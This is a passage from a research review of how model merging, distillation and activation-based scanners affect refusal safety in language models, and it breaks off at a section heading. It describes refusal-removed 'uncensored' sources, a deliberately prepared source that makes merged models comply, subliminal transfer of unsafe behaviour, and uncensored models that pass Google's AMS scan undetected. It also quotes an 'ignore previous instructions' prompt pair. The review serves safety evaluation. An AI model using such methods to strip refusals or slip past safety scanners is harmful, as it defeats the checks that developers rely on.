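Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that one misaligned source model can compromise the merged model even when the other sources are aligned. According to Ma and colleagues, Hammoud's team measured this by running Llama Guard on answers to a fixed set of prompts.

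Ma and colleagues partly confirmed the finding with 120 merges. They used three chat models, four merging methods, five values of $\lambda$ and two kinds of source: a model fine-tuned on maths and an "uncensored" model with its refusal direction erased from the weights. The table shows the share of 400 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer under the simplest method, which adds $\lambda$ times the task vector. An answer counted only if two judges both labelled it harmful.

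| Chat model | Unmerged | Maths, λ = 0.2 | Maths, 0.6 | Maths, 1.0 | Uncensored, λ = 0.2 | Uncensored, 0.6 | Uncensored, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

The uncensored source made every model less safe, and the effect grew as its weight increased. The maths source did not make Qwen or Llama less safe. It seems to have made them safer, but Ma and colleagues trace most of that gain to copyright requests that the judges had scored wrongly. Mistral, which refused least to begin with, became less safe with either source.

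The four methods never differed by more than 3.5 percentage points, but each merge added a single task vector to the model it came from, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve. At $\lambda=1$, the merge is simply the fine-tuned model. The results are therefore closer to a study of fine-tuning at partial strength than to a test of combining several specialized models, and they can't really support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the task vector matters and the algorithm doesn't.

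*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tests merges of all ten pairs from a pool of five task-specific models built on aligned Llama 2 models. On plain AdvBench requests, the merged models gave almost no harmful answers on average. AdvBench is an easy test for Llama 2, but the result is still evidence against the idea that merging in itself destroys refusal. However, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately prepare a model that refuses harmful requests when tested alone but makes a merged model comply with them, so testing the source models separately does not guarantee that the merged model will refuse.

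Ma and colleagues also tried to detect unsafe sources from their weights alone. They subtracted the weights of an uncensored copy of Qwen from those of the original, took the main directions of the difference at each layer, and calculated the fraction of a new task vector's squared length that lay along them. This fraction was 0.99 for an uncensored model made with the same recipe and about 0.001 for models fine-tuned on maths, code, medicine, finance or law.

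This test fails on some models made with other recipes. Of six public "uncensored" versions of Qwen2.5-7B, five gave harmful answers to 42 to 68% of requests, but their shares were 0.99, 0.32, 0.29, 0.002 and 0.001. The model with a share of 0.001 had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. Merging it into Qwen at $\lambda=0.6$ raised harmful answers from 20% to 47%, although its weights were indistinguishable from those of a maths model.

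### A grader merged with a refuser

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, come closest to studying how merging affects a model's recognition of harm rather than its refusals. They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. One copy, the grader, learned from about 9,000 medical prompts in the CARES dataset to assign one of four levels of harm. The other, the refuser, learned from about 262,000 WildJailbreak examples to refuse harmful requests written as jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weights, and repeated the experiment with a refuser trained on only 9,000 examples (the "matched" columns).

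| Model | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts answered | Grading, matched | Jailbreaks refused, matched | Benign answered, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% | | | |
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
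| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

With the full data, every merged model kept most of the refuser's resistance to jailbreaks and lost nearly all of the grader's accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of the task vectors. The refuser's was four to five times as long as the grader's in every layer (0.84 to 1.41, against 0.20 to 0.35). The two skills do not seem to have required opposite changes to the weights, because the cosine similarity between the task vectors was 0.011, which means they were almost exactly at right angles, as in the two-weight example.

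Size explains the TIES result fairly well. Task vectors at right angles can still disagree about the sign of many individual weights, and the refuser won 73.5% of those conflicts. (Choudhary and colleagues say that trimming favours the larger update too, but TIES trims each task vector separately, so that step shouldn't.)

This explanation fits the linear result much less well. When two task vectors are at right angles, averaging keeps half of each, however long the other one is. With a cosine of 0.011 and a length ratio of 4.5, the merged model still moves about 52% as far along the grader's task vector as the grader did. Perhaps half of the grader's task vector isn't enough to make a model write the right label. Merging the grader with the original model instead of the refuser would test this directly.

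The matched-data rerun, meant to separate the size of the weight changes from the amount of training data, cut the share of large weight changes in the refuser about fortyfold. If the size difference had been the whole cause, grading ability should have recovered, but accuracy stayed at 10.5% or lower for three of the four methods. Only DARE-TIES reversed, with 20.0% accuracy and 29.2% of jailbreaks refused. That fits the size explanation, but DARE-TIES deletes entries at random, so chance could also have produced some of the reversal. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the new refuser was also weaker on its own, so the rerun reduced both the size of its weight changes and its skill. They propose rescaling the original task vectors to the same length before merging, which would be a much better test.

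They also looked for damage in the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. For each model, they searched for a small set of heads that was enough to preserve performance. The grader needed 76 of 104 heads and the refuser 63, with 46 in common. After linear merging, 43% of the heads that only the grader had needed were still necessary, compared with 82% for the refuser. After SLERP merging, the figures were 67% and 71%. The weights were so nearly parallel that the merging software's SLERP reduced to linear averaging, and the two merged models behaved almost identically. The difference between their head counts therefore probably reflects how unreliable the search is, which makes the linear figures weak evidence of selective damage to the grader.

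### Losing the labels or losing the recognition

Grading accuracy is a poor measure of the "recognition" in the paper's subtitle, *When Refusal Overwrites Recognition*. To grade a prompt correctly, the model has to judge it, map that judgement to one of four levels and write the level in the expected form. A failure at any of these steps makes the answer wrong.

Among the unmerged models, the refuser scored 0.8% on grading and the original Gemma scored 0.3%. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so these models were probably not producing usable levels. Yet the refuser refused 88.0% of jailbreaks and only 26.2% of benign prompts, so it could distinguish many jailbreaks from benign prompts.

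The merged models also continued to refuse harmful prompts more often than benign ones. The linear merge refused 81.1% of jailbreaks and 19.0% of benign prompts, a gap of 62.1 points, compared with 61.8 for the refuser. The TIES and DARE-TIES merges had smaller gaps of 56.5 and 58.2 points, still far above the original model's 21.6. So the merge lost the ability to state a level of harm, but its behaviour still reflected the coarse distinction between harmful and benign. It is unknown whether the finer distinctions survived inside the model.

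Researchers could settle part of this fairly easily by comparing the probabilities the merged model gives to the four levels and taking the highest as its answer, instead of letting it write freely. If accuracy rose well above 25%, much of the apparent collapse would be a problem with the output format. A probe trained to predict the level from the hidden states could detect the information even if the model never used it in a reply.

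### Merging as a repair

Merging can also undo some of the damage from fine-tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, mix a fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}=\theta_{\text{chat}}+\lambda\tau .$$

This just shortens the task vector. It works if refusal recovers faster than the new skill fades as $\lambda$ falls.

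Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on harmless data for reasoning, medical dialogue, code and tool use. The rate of harmful answers rose in every case. Linear interpolation often brought the rate back close to the chat model's level while keeping or improving task performance. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining fine-tuning, helped only slightly. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by task performance on held-out data, so they didn't tune the mixture to the safety tests. But both safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, contain only harmful requests, so they can't detect over-refusal.

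The method helps less when the fine-tuning itself removed refusal. In Ma and colleagues' Qwen results, shortening the uncensored task vector to a fifth of its length still left 26.8% of answers harmful, compared with 19.5% for the original model.

Repairing a model's safety by merging it with an earlier version requires the safety-tested chat model, not the pretrained model that the chat model was built from. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes chat models with their pretrained versions, which have had no refusal training. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the pretrained model's level.

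Interpolation shortens every layer's update equally, including layers where fine-tuning did no harm. SafeMERGE is more selective. In outline, it takes the weight difference between an aligned and an unaligned model as a guide to what safety training changed in each layer. It projects the fine-tuned layer's update $\Delta W_\ell$ onto the subspace of that difference and calculates

$$\rho_\ell=\cos\big(\Delta W_\ell,\ P_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell\big),$$

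where $P_\ell$ is the projection. If $\rho_\ell$ is below a threshold, it treats the layer as having departed from safe behaviour and merges it with the same layer of a safety-aligned model. Other layers keep their fine-tuned weights. Its developers report fewer harmful outputs than with competing defences across four models, at little or no cost to task performance.

Ma and colleagues tested a variant on Qwen merged with the uncensored model. They derived their subspace from the removal of refusal, so they reversed the rule and deleted a layer's update if too much of it lay *inside* the subspace. This removed 57 of 339 layer updates and cut harmful answers from 46.0% to 16.5%. Their own method, SubSafe-Merge, which removes only the part of each update inside the subspace, cut harmful answers to 18.2%. Maths accuracy stayed at about 80% with both methods.

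About 99% of the uncensored task vector's squared length lay in the subspace, so removing that part leaves little except the original Qwen, which also scored 80% in maths. The experiment therefore shows that the repair can undo a known change, but the unchanged maths score doesn't show that it can preserve a useful skill from a source that also damages refusal. On the source that had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, SubSafe-Merge reduced harmful answers only from 47% to 45%.

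### Harm separation in merged models

All the evidence above comes from models' replies or weights, not from direct measurements of hidden-state separation. Such measurements are very scarce for merged models, so nobody yet knows how often merging rotates the harmfulness direction, shifts the scores along it, or brings the harmful and harmless classes closer together.

A rough calculation gives some idea of what to expect from linear merging. If both task vectors are small, the merged model's hidden states are close to the average of its sources'. The difference between its harmful and benign class means is then the average of their differences. Suppose each source has a separation of 4, as in the earlier worked example, and the angle between their harmfulness directions has cosine $c$. With unchanged scatter, the merged model's separation is

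$$D_{\text{merge}}=4\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} .$$

Even at $c=0.5$ this is about 3.5, so most of the separation should survive. An old threshold is more likely to fail. If one source model is unchanged and the scores for both classes in the other have dropped by 3, the merged scores drop by 1.5, and the share of harmful requests above the threshold falls from 98% to about 69%.

The calculation fails when the changes are large or the method isn't linear, and TIES and DARE can produce weights far from the average. But the effect of merging on harm separation would be easy to check. A merged model's hidden states are the same length as its sources', so a researcher can apply the same frozen probe to the original, each source and the merge, using the same matched prompts.

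## Distilling a smaller model

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs without copying the teacher's weights, so the student's refusals must come from the training examples or from its own initial weights.

### Written answers and token probabilities

In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts and the student trains on them, as in ordinary fine-tuning. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is low when the student gives each of those tokens a high probability $q$:

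$$\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The student can instead learn from the probability $p$ that the teacher gives to every token $v$ in the vocabulary at each position:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{prob}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\frac{p(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the teacher would open its reply to a borderline request with a refusal 70% of the time. Training the student on a single written refusal pushes it towards refusing every time, while training it on the teacher's probabilities pushes it towards refusing 70% of the time. Training on probabilities normally requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies often keep private, and a student with the same vocabulary as the teacher.

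The second loss is the forward KL divergence, which mainly punishes the student for neglecting tokens that the teacher favours. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the reverse KL divergence, which mainly punishes it for favouring tokens that the teacher finds unlikely. Many projects combine the two kinds of training:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{prob}}.$$

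### What to compare a student with

A teacher's harmfulness direction often can't be applied directly to its student, because the teacher's hidden states have more dimensions. Even if the dimensions matched, the same coordinate would usually represent different things in two separately trained networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare the two models' representations despite these differences, but it doesn't take into account which prompts are harmful.

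If the student was already a chat model with refusal training, the natural reference is the student before distillation. It has the same architecture, and its developer has presumably tested it. A student that started as a pretrained base model has no safe earlier version. Comparing it with the base model shows what distillation changed, but intact separation would be weak evidence of safety, because Lee and colleagues found that base models separate harmful from benign prompts nearly as well as chat models do.

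DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six student models. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), five started from base models and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, started from a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

It is easy to compare a distilled model with the wrong starting model. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses an instruction-tuned model as the "before" version of every student. It reports that distillation lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score on multiple-choice questions about risky content by 9.76 percentage points. But that student started from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, so it never had the safety training it supposedly lost. The 9.76 points are the difference between two models trained separately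 from the same base.

### Harmless data, with and without a chat template

Budathoki and colleagues used students that already refused harmful requests. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. They trained the students with LoRA for eight passes over 11,435 harmless examples from Dolly, using the combined loss with $\alpha=0.5$. Half of the loss was therefore ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly's written answers.

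One version of each student was trained on the examples in its chat template, and another was trained on the same examples as plain text. Both versions were then tested for safety using the chat template. The last four columns give attack success on four sets of harmful requests.

| Student | Training format | Cosine with original direction | Projection gap | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
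|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before distillation | | 20.38 | 3.0% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| | Plain text | 0.97 | 20.87 | 3.1% | 6.0% | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| | Chat template | 0.75 | 18.48 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 30.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemma | Before distillation | | 368.78 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| | Plain text | 0.99 | 355.76 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| | Chat template | 0.53 | 175.60 | 4.0% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 19.6% |
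| Qwen | Before distillation | | 118.45 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 17.7% |
| | Plain text | 0.99 | 110.69 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 34.9% | 17.8% |
| | Chat template | 0.54 | 83.21 | 5.9% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 30.8% |

Training in the chat template led to more harmful answers in all twelve comparisons. It also rotated the refusal direction and narrowed the gap in all three models. The gap along the original direction fell to about 68% of its starting value in Llama and 38% in Qwen, compared with a quarter in Gemma, as calculated earlier. Budathoki and colleagues don't divide the gaps by the spread of the hidden states, so these figures don't measure how much harder it became to tell the classes apart.

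The turned directions still affected refusal. In a test on only 40 prompts, erasing the chat-trained student's own direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. The rate fell from 35% to 20% in Llama, but nine of the 40 replies had become repetitive or off-topic.

The size of the internal change poorly predicted the size of the behavioural change. Gemma lost about half its gap and its HarmBench score rose by 8.0 points, while Llama lost only 9% of its gap and its score rose by 27.6 points. SORRY-Bench scores matched the changes in the gaps better, with by far the largest rise in Gemma, perhaps because the harmful prompts for the internal measurement also came from SORRY-Bench. The benign prompts came from Dolly, the dataset the students had trained on, so some of the internal change may come from learning to answer Dolly's questions,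 especially when training and measurement both used the chat template.

Plain-text training looks much safer here, but its effects also depend on the test format. When Budathoki and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench without the chat template, the plain-trained Gemma gave harmful answers 41.0% of the time, up from 19.9% before distillation. Qwen's rate rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, slightly above the chat-trained version's 54.1%. The standard tests use the chat template, so they seem to miss much of the damage from plain-text training. Budathoki and colleagues suggest training on plain text and deploying with the chat template. That would protect a hosted service fairly well, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the template out.

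The students trained on plain text also learned less than those trained with the chat template. Gemma's word overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain text, compared with 30.2 with the template. The small internal changes, intact refusals and modest improvement could all mean that plain-text training barely changed how the model behaves in chat.

The teacher may not have added much to the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same chat-formatted data gave SORRY-Bench scores of 53.2% for Gemma and 41.7% for Qwen, close to the distilled students' 51.4% and 41.0%. (Other fine-tuning results in the paper need care. The AdvBench and JailbreakBench scores for Llama and Gemma seem to be fractions in a table of percentages. One of them, 0.0096, is 5 out of AdvBench's 520 prompts, or 0.96%. The score for Gemma fine-tuned on plain text is 28.71% in one table and 17.80% in another.)

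Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the damage depends more on the combination of teacher and student templates than on the student's template, which they conclude is the main cause. Gemma's SORRY-Bench score was 18.3% with the chat template for the student only, 16.9% with it for the teacher only, and 51.4% with it for both.

### The Llama student with an intact gap

The plain-trained Llama may be the most important case for a release test. Its HarmBench score rose by 17.6 points, but a check based on either internal measurement would have passed it, because its gap was slightly wider than before and its direction had hardly turned.

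The gap and the HarmBench score were measured on different prompts, so they conflict less than they appear to. On SORRY-Bench, which supplied the harmful prompts for the gap, harmful answers rose by only 0.6 points. HarmBench used 320 harmful behaviours, each with five test prompts written by another model. The student may have kept its separation on the SORRY-Bench prompts but lost it on the HarmBench prompts, where nobody measured it.

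The rise may also be due to chance. The Llama trained on plain text scored 12.6% on HarmBench with reverse KL instead of forward KL, almost the same as before distillation. It scored 12.5% with both losses together, 11.4% when only the teacher used the chat template, and 12.2% after ordinary plain-text fine-tuning. Putting half of the examples in the chat template should have raised the score, but the result was 23.1%, lower than the 29.8% for plain text alone. Budathoki and colleagues averaged SORRY-Bench over three random seeds but mention no repeats for HarmBench. A second training run would take fairly little compute and would show whether this is a real case of refusal failing while the separation remains.

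### Learning from a safer teacher

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make student models safer by training them on refusals from a careful teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. The teacher answered 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a safety dataset in ten languages. The students learned only from its written answers because OpenAI doesn't reveal the model's token probabilities.

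The student models were Llama-3-8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, all trained with LoRA. They were tested on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Six of those languages were absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives the share of harmful replies, then accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Student | Before | All answers, main run | All answers, mean of 4 or 5 runs | Simple refusals only | Maths before | Maths, all answers | Maths, simple refusals |
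|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Gemma clearly became less safe, and Qwen had a smaller but consistent decline. Three of the four Llama runs ended below the starting rate, although Zhang, Liu and colleagues say that all three students got worse. The paper gives Llama's mean as 12.73%, but the four listed runs average 12.37%. Llama did become less coherent, with more replies that were irrelevant or made no sense.

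Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame three things: the training answers, weaknesses that the students copied from the teacher and magnified, and the loss of earlier safety training. They have the most evidence for the first. A judge model classed 57.2% of the training answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which are harmless but discuss a sensitive subject in some depth. For example, when asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, o1-mini discussed motorways and employment before dismissing them. A student could learn from such answers to engage with a dangerous request without learning where the teacher stops.

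Training on the simple refusals alone brought Llama and Qwen below their original rates and reduced the damage to Gemma. But this also removed the remaining 9.7% of answers, including any harmful ones from the teacher, so the boundary answers may not have caused all of the earlier loss of safety. Maths scores fell about as much as before, which suggests that this kind of forgetting hadn't made Llama and Qwen less safe. MultiJail has no benign prompts, so it doesn't test whether the students now over-refuse.

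A student model can become less safe by training on clean-looking data from a less safe teacher. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that students lost some safety after training on benign answers from a teacher whose safety the experimenters had deliberately weakened. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students picked up unsafe habits from filtered records of another AI agent's work. The effect was 20 points above a control in one setting, though it varied a lot between training runs. Scores on general tests stayed close to the baseline, so inspecting the data or running an ordinary quality check would have given little warning.

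### Distilled reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek trained its six students on about 800,000 samples written by R1. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note that one stage of R1's training used a safety reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts, but they found no record of such training for the students. DeepSeek's paper names only maths, science and coding benchmarks for them.

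The 70-billion-parameter student can be compared directly with Llama 3.3, the model it was trained from. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found the student less safe on all four of their tests. The rate of safe replies fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad set of policy violations, from 27.1% to 22.3% on cyberattacks, from 70.4% to 43.2% on abuse of a code interpreter, and from an already low 4% to zero on phishing. The student also refused 4.4% of safe prompts on XSTest, up from 2.4%. That is only about five more prompts out of 250, but it means a general drift towards compliance doesn't explain the result.

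The same pair had more mixed results on the Chinese tests by Zhang, Lei and colleagues. The student was worse at identifying risky content (82.6% correct, down from 87.4%), but it refused slightly more risky questions and its rate of harmful replies halved, from 6.9% to 3.5%. Zhou and colleagues also found that the student was 35 points less safe on security risks but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

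Reasoning also makes refusal harder to predict from the hidden states at the end of a prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four reasoning models write several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers for each chain. On some prompts, the model refused after one chain and complied after another. In R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the opening sentence of the chain often determined whether the model complied. Chains that opened with the question of how someone might commit identity theft led to an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1, while those that opened with the observation that someone was asking how to do it led to a score of 0.00. The same openings had a similar effect in a Qwen student of R1.

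The prompt's hidden states are identical in all those runs, so no measurement of them could predict an individual run's outcome. But Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because the outcome varied, and on many other prompts it didn't.

A measurement during the reasoning can also miss the failure. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, including models distilled from R1, the probe's refusal score rose and stayed about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and start the answer. Scaling down about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, reduced attack success to below 10%.

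The high scores don't prove that the models were about to refuse, because the probe could have learned to detect dangerous subjects instead. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of AdvBench requests and on normal replies from a general chat dataset. The drop is better evidence, since safer reasoning models showed little or no drop at the same point. Either way, the students' hidden states still carried a strong sign of a harmful request shortly before the students answered it.

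## Scanning a model's activations before release

In April 2026 Google released the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), a free tool that measures a model's harm separation and uses it to grade the whole model. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) presents it as an automatic check that blocks unsafe models before deployment. Messenger, who introduced the scanner, cites a survey by Sokhansanj that found 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety training on Hugging Face. These models complied with 74 to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the original models.

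A scan runs 96 prompts through the model, although the launch post says it works "without sending a single prompt". The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU because the model never writes a reply. The Refusal Template Stability Index, by contrast, requires replies to harmful prompts.

### How the scanner grades a model

The 96 prompts form 16 pairs for each of three concepts. The pair quoted earlier, about building an explosive device or a birdhouse, is an example of "harmful content." An "injection resistance" pair contrasts an instruction to ignore previous instructions with a request to summarize a document. A "refusal capability" pair contrasts a request for malware that steals personal data with a request for code that organizes personal files. This last concept contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, as the first does, so it doesn't measure refusal despite its name.

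The scanner then takes four steps:

1. It records the hidden state of each prompt's last token at layers between 40 and 80% of the model's depth.
2. At each of these layers, it calculates the separation $D$, as defined earlier.
3. For each concept, it keeps the layer with the largest separation.
4. It grades the model on the lowest of the three scores. Above 3.5 is a pass, 2.0 to 3.5 is a warning, and below 2.0 is critical.

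If the projections are bell-shaped, a separation of 3.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.993 and a separation of 2.0 to about 0.92. In a model just below the critical line, a harmful prompt would still score higher than a benign one about nine times out of ten.

This first test needs no reference model. An optional second test compares the build with the model it is supposed to be. To pass, the cosine similarity between their directions must be above 0.8, and the build's separation must differ from the reference model's by less than 20%. The tool's documentation, *AMS*, sets a looser cosine threshold of 0.7.

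### The test on 14 models

Messenger scanned 14 models and gave each one 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A reply counted as a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 250 characters. The table gives the scores for harmful content. "Edited" models are copies altered to stop them refusing.

| Model | Type | Score | 95% interval | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chat | 8.37 | 3.64 to 7.95 | 30% |
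| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat | 4.94 | 2.79 to 6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat | 4.80 | 2.87 to 8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chat | 4.66 | 2.91 to 7.21 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chat | 4.55 | 3.23 to 6.70 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat | 1.39 | 0.95 to 2.74 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Edited | 3.33 | 1.82 to 5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Edited | 4.54 | 2.53 to 6.61 | 100% |
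| DarkIdol (Llama-3.1-8B) | Uncensored | 5.45 | 2.36 to 6.08 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Uncensored | 1.38 | 0.46 to 2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama-3-8B) | Uncensored | 1.32 | 1.22 to 4.08 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Base | 0.48 | 0.52 to 1.63 | 88% |

Models with higher scores tended to comply less. The correlation was −0.546 ($p=0.043$), so the score accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not significant. Most of the relationship comes from the difference between the ordinary chat models and the rest. Among the six chat models that passed, the correlation works out to about 0.04, so a higher passing score doesn't mean a model refuses more.

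The compliance rates are rough. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 57% of requests here, but it refused at least 92% of AdvBench requests when Lee and colleagues tested it. The two sets of requests differ, and a search for stock phrases can miss refusals or count a base model's rambling continuation of a prompt as compliance.

Messenger originally set the thresholds using the same 14 models that the test was meant to judge. For a fairer check, Messenger left out one model at a time, reset the thresholds using the other 13 and graded the one left out. This gave the right grade for 10 of the 14 models (71%). The pass threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out. At 4.55, the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B would be exactly at the threshold.

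The 71% slightly understates the scanner's performance, because a grade counted as right only if it matched the model's label. Mistral-7B counted as an error because it is sold as an ordinary chat model, but it complied with 95% of the requests, so a critical grade was reasonable. The edited Llama counted as an error because it was graded critical instead of warning. If the task were only to separate the eight models that complied at least 75% of the time from the other six, the scanner would have got 12 of the 14 right, with the two serious errors, the edited Gemma and DarkIdol, remaining.

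The scores are also imprecise because each concept has only 16 pairs. Messenger resampled the pairs 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for each of the 42 scores, three per model. The median interval was 3.36 wide, more than twice the width of the warning band, and 62% of the intervals crossed the pass line. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval instead of the score. That rule would have caught both serious misses, but it would also have denied a pass to four of the six chat models that deserved one, including Gemma 2 9B, which complied with only 5% of the requests.

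### Four internal signatures

Messenger sorts the altered models into four classes by what has changed inside them.

| Internal signature | Example | Score | Cosine with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation collapses | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| Separation falls and the direction turns | Edited Llama | 3.33 | 0.45 on average, 0.30 at lowest |
| The direction turns but separation holds | Edited Gemma | 4.54 | 0.84 on average, 0.70 at lowest |
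| Neither changes much | DarkIdol | 5.45 | Described as intact |

The first class also includes the base Llama models, and each of the other three has only one example, so this is more a description of a few models than an established taxonomy. It is still useful for predicting which of the scanner's tests can work on which models. The first test should catch the first two classes, and the second should catch the third.

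The edited Llama fails both tests. Its separation was 41% below the original's when each model was measured at its own best layer. When both were measured at the original's best layer, it was 57% lower, at 2.42 compared with 5.67. Choosing the best layer separately for each model had hidden part of the damage, a problem described in the earlier section on measurement.

The edited Gemma passed the first test. Messenger counts it as caught by the second, but that is doubtful. At the layer where Messenger compared it with the original, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the published limits. The cosine fell below 0.8 at some other layers but never below 0.70, so the model would probably also satisfy the looser limit in the tool's documentation. Raising the cosine limit to 0.9 would catch this model, but Messenger didn't measure how many harmlessly fine-tuned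 models would then fail.

DarkIdol is the scanner's clearest failure. The first version of *AMS* (2026) noted that the model had "unexpectedly passed" and suggested that its "uncensored" label might be wrong. A later behavioural test ruled that out, because DarkIdol complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Its separation was at least 4.01 at every layer between 20% and 90% of its depth, so choosing another layer wouldn't have helped. The later paper is clearly more cautious than the launch post and advises against using the scanner as the only safety gate.

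Messenger concludes that models like DarkIdol are undetectable from mid-layer activations alone. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that these two measurements miss them. For instance, the scanner doesn't keep the reference model's threshold, so it would miss a change in which both classes shift along an unchanged direction, as in the earlier worked example. Nobody has reported whether this happened in DarkIdol. The change could also be mainly in the last few layers, where Guo and colleagues found the sharpest effects of benign fine-tuning on refusal.

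### The quantization check

Messenger also scanned Llama-3.1-8B at lower precision. Its harmful-content score fell 4.4%, from 5.67 at 16 bits to 5.42 at 4 bits, which was the largest change in any of the three concepts. Dolphin 2.9 scored 1.32 at both precisions, so quantization didn't make a failing model pass.

Google takes this as evidence that the scanner works on quantized models, and compressing the weights doesn't seem to disturb the measurement. But Messenger didn't test whether the quantized Llama refused as often as the original, so the check can't show that the scanner would detect a build that refused less often. Kadadekar's results suggest that it might not, since the refusal direction barely changed even in the builds with the largest reported drops in refusals.

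### Why base models score so low

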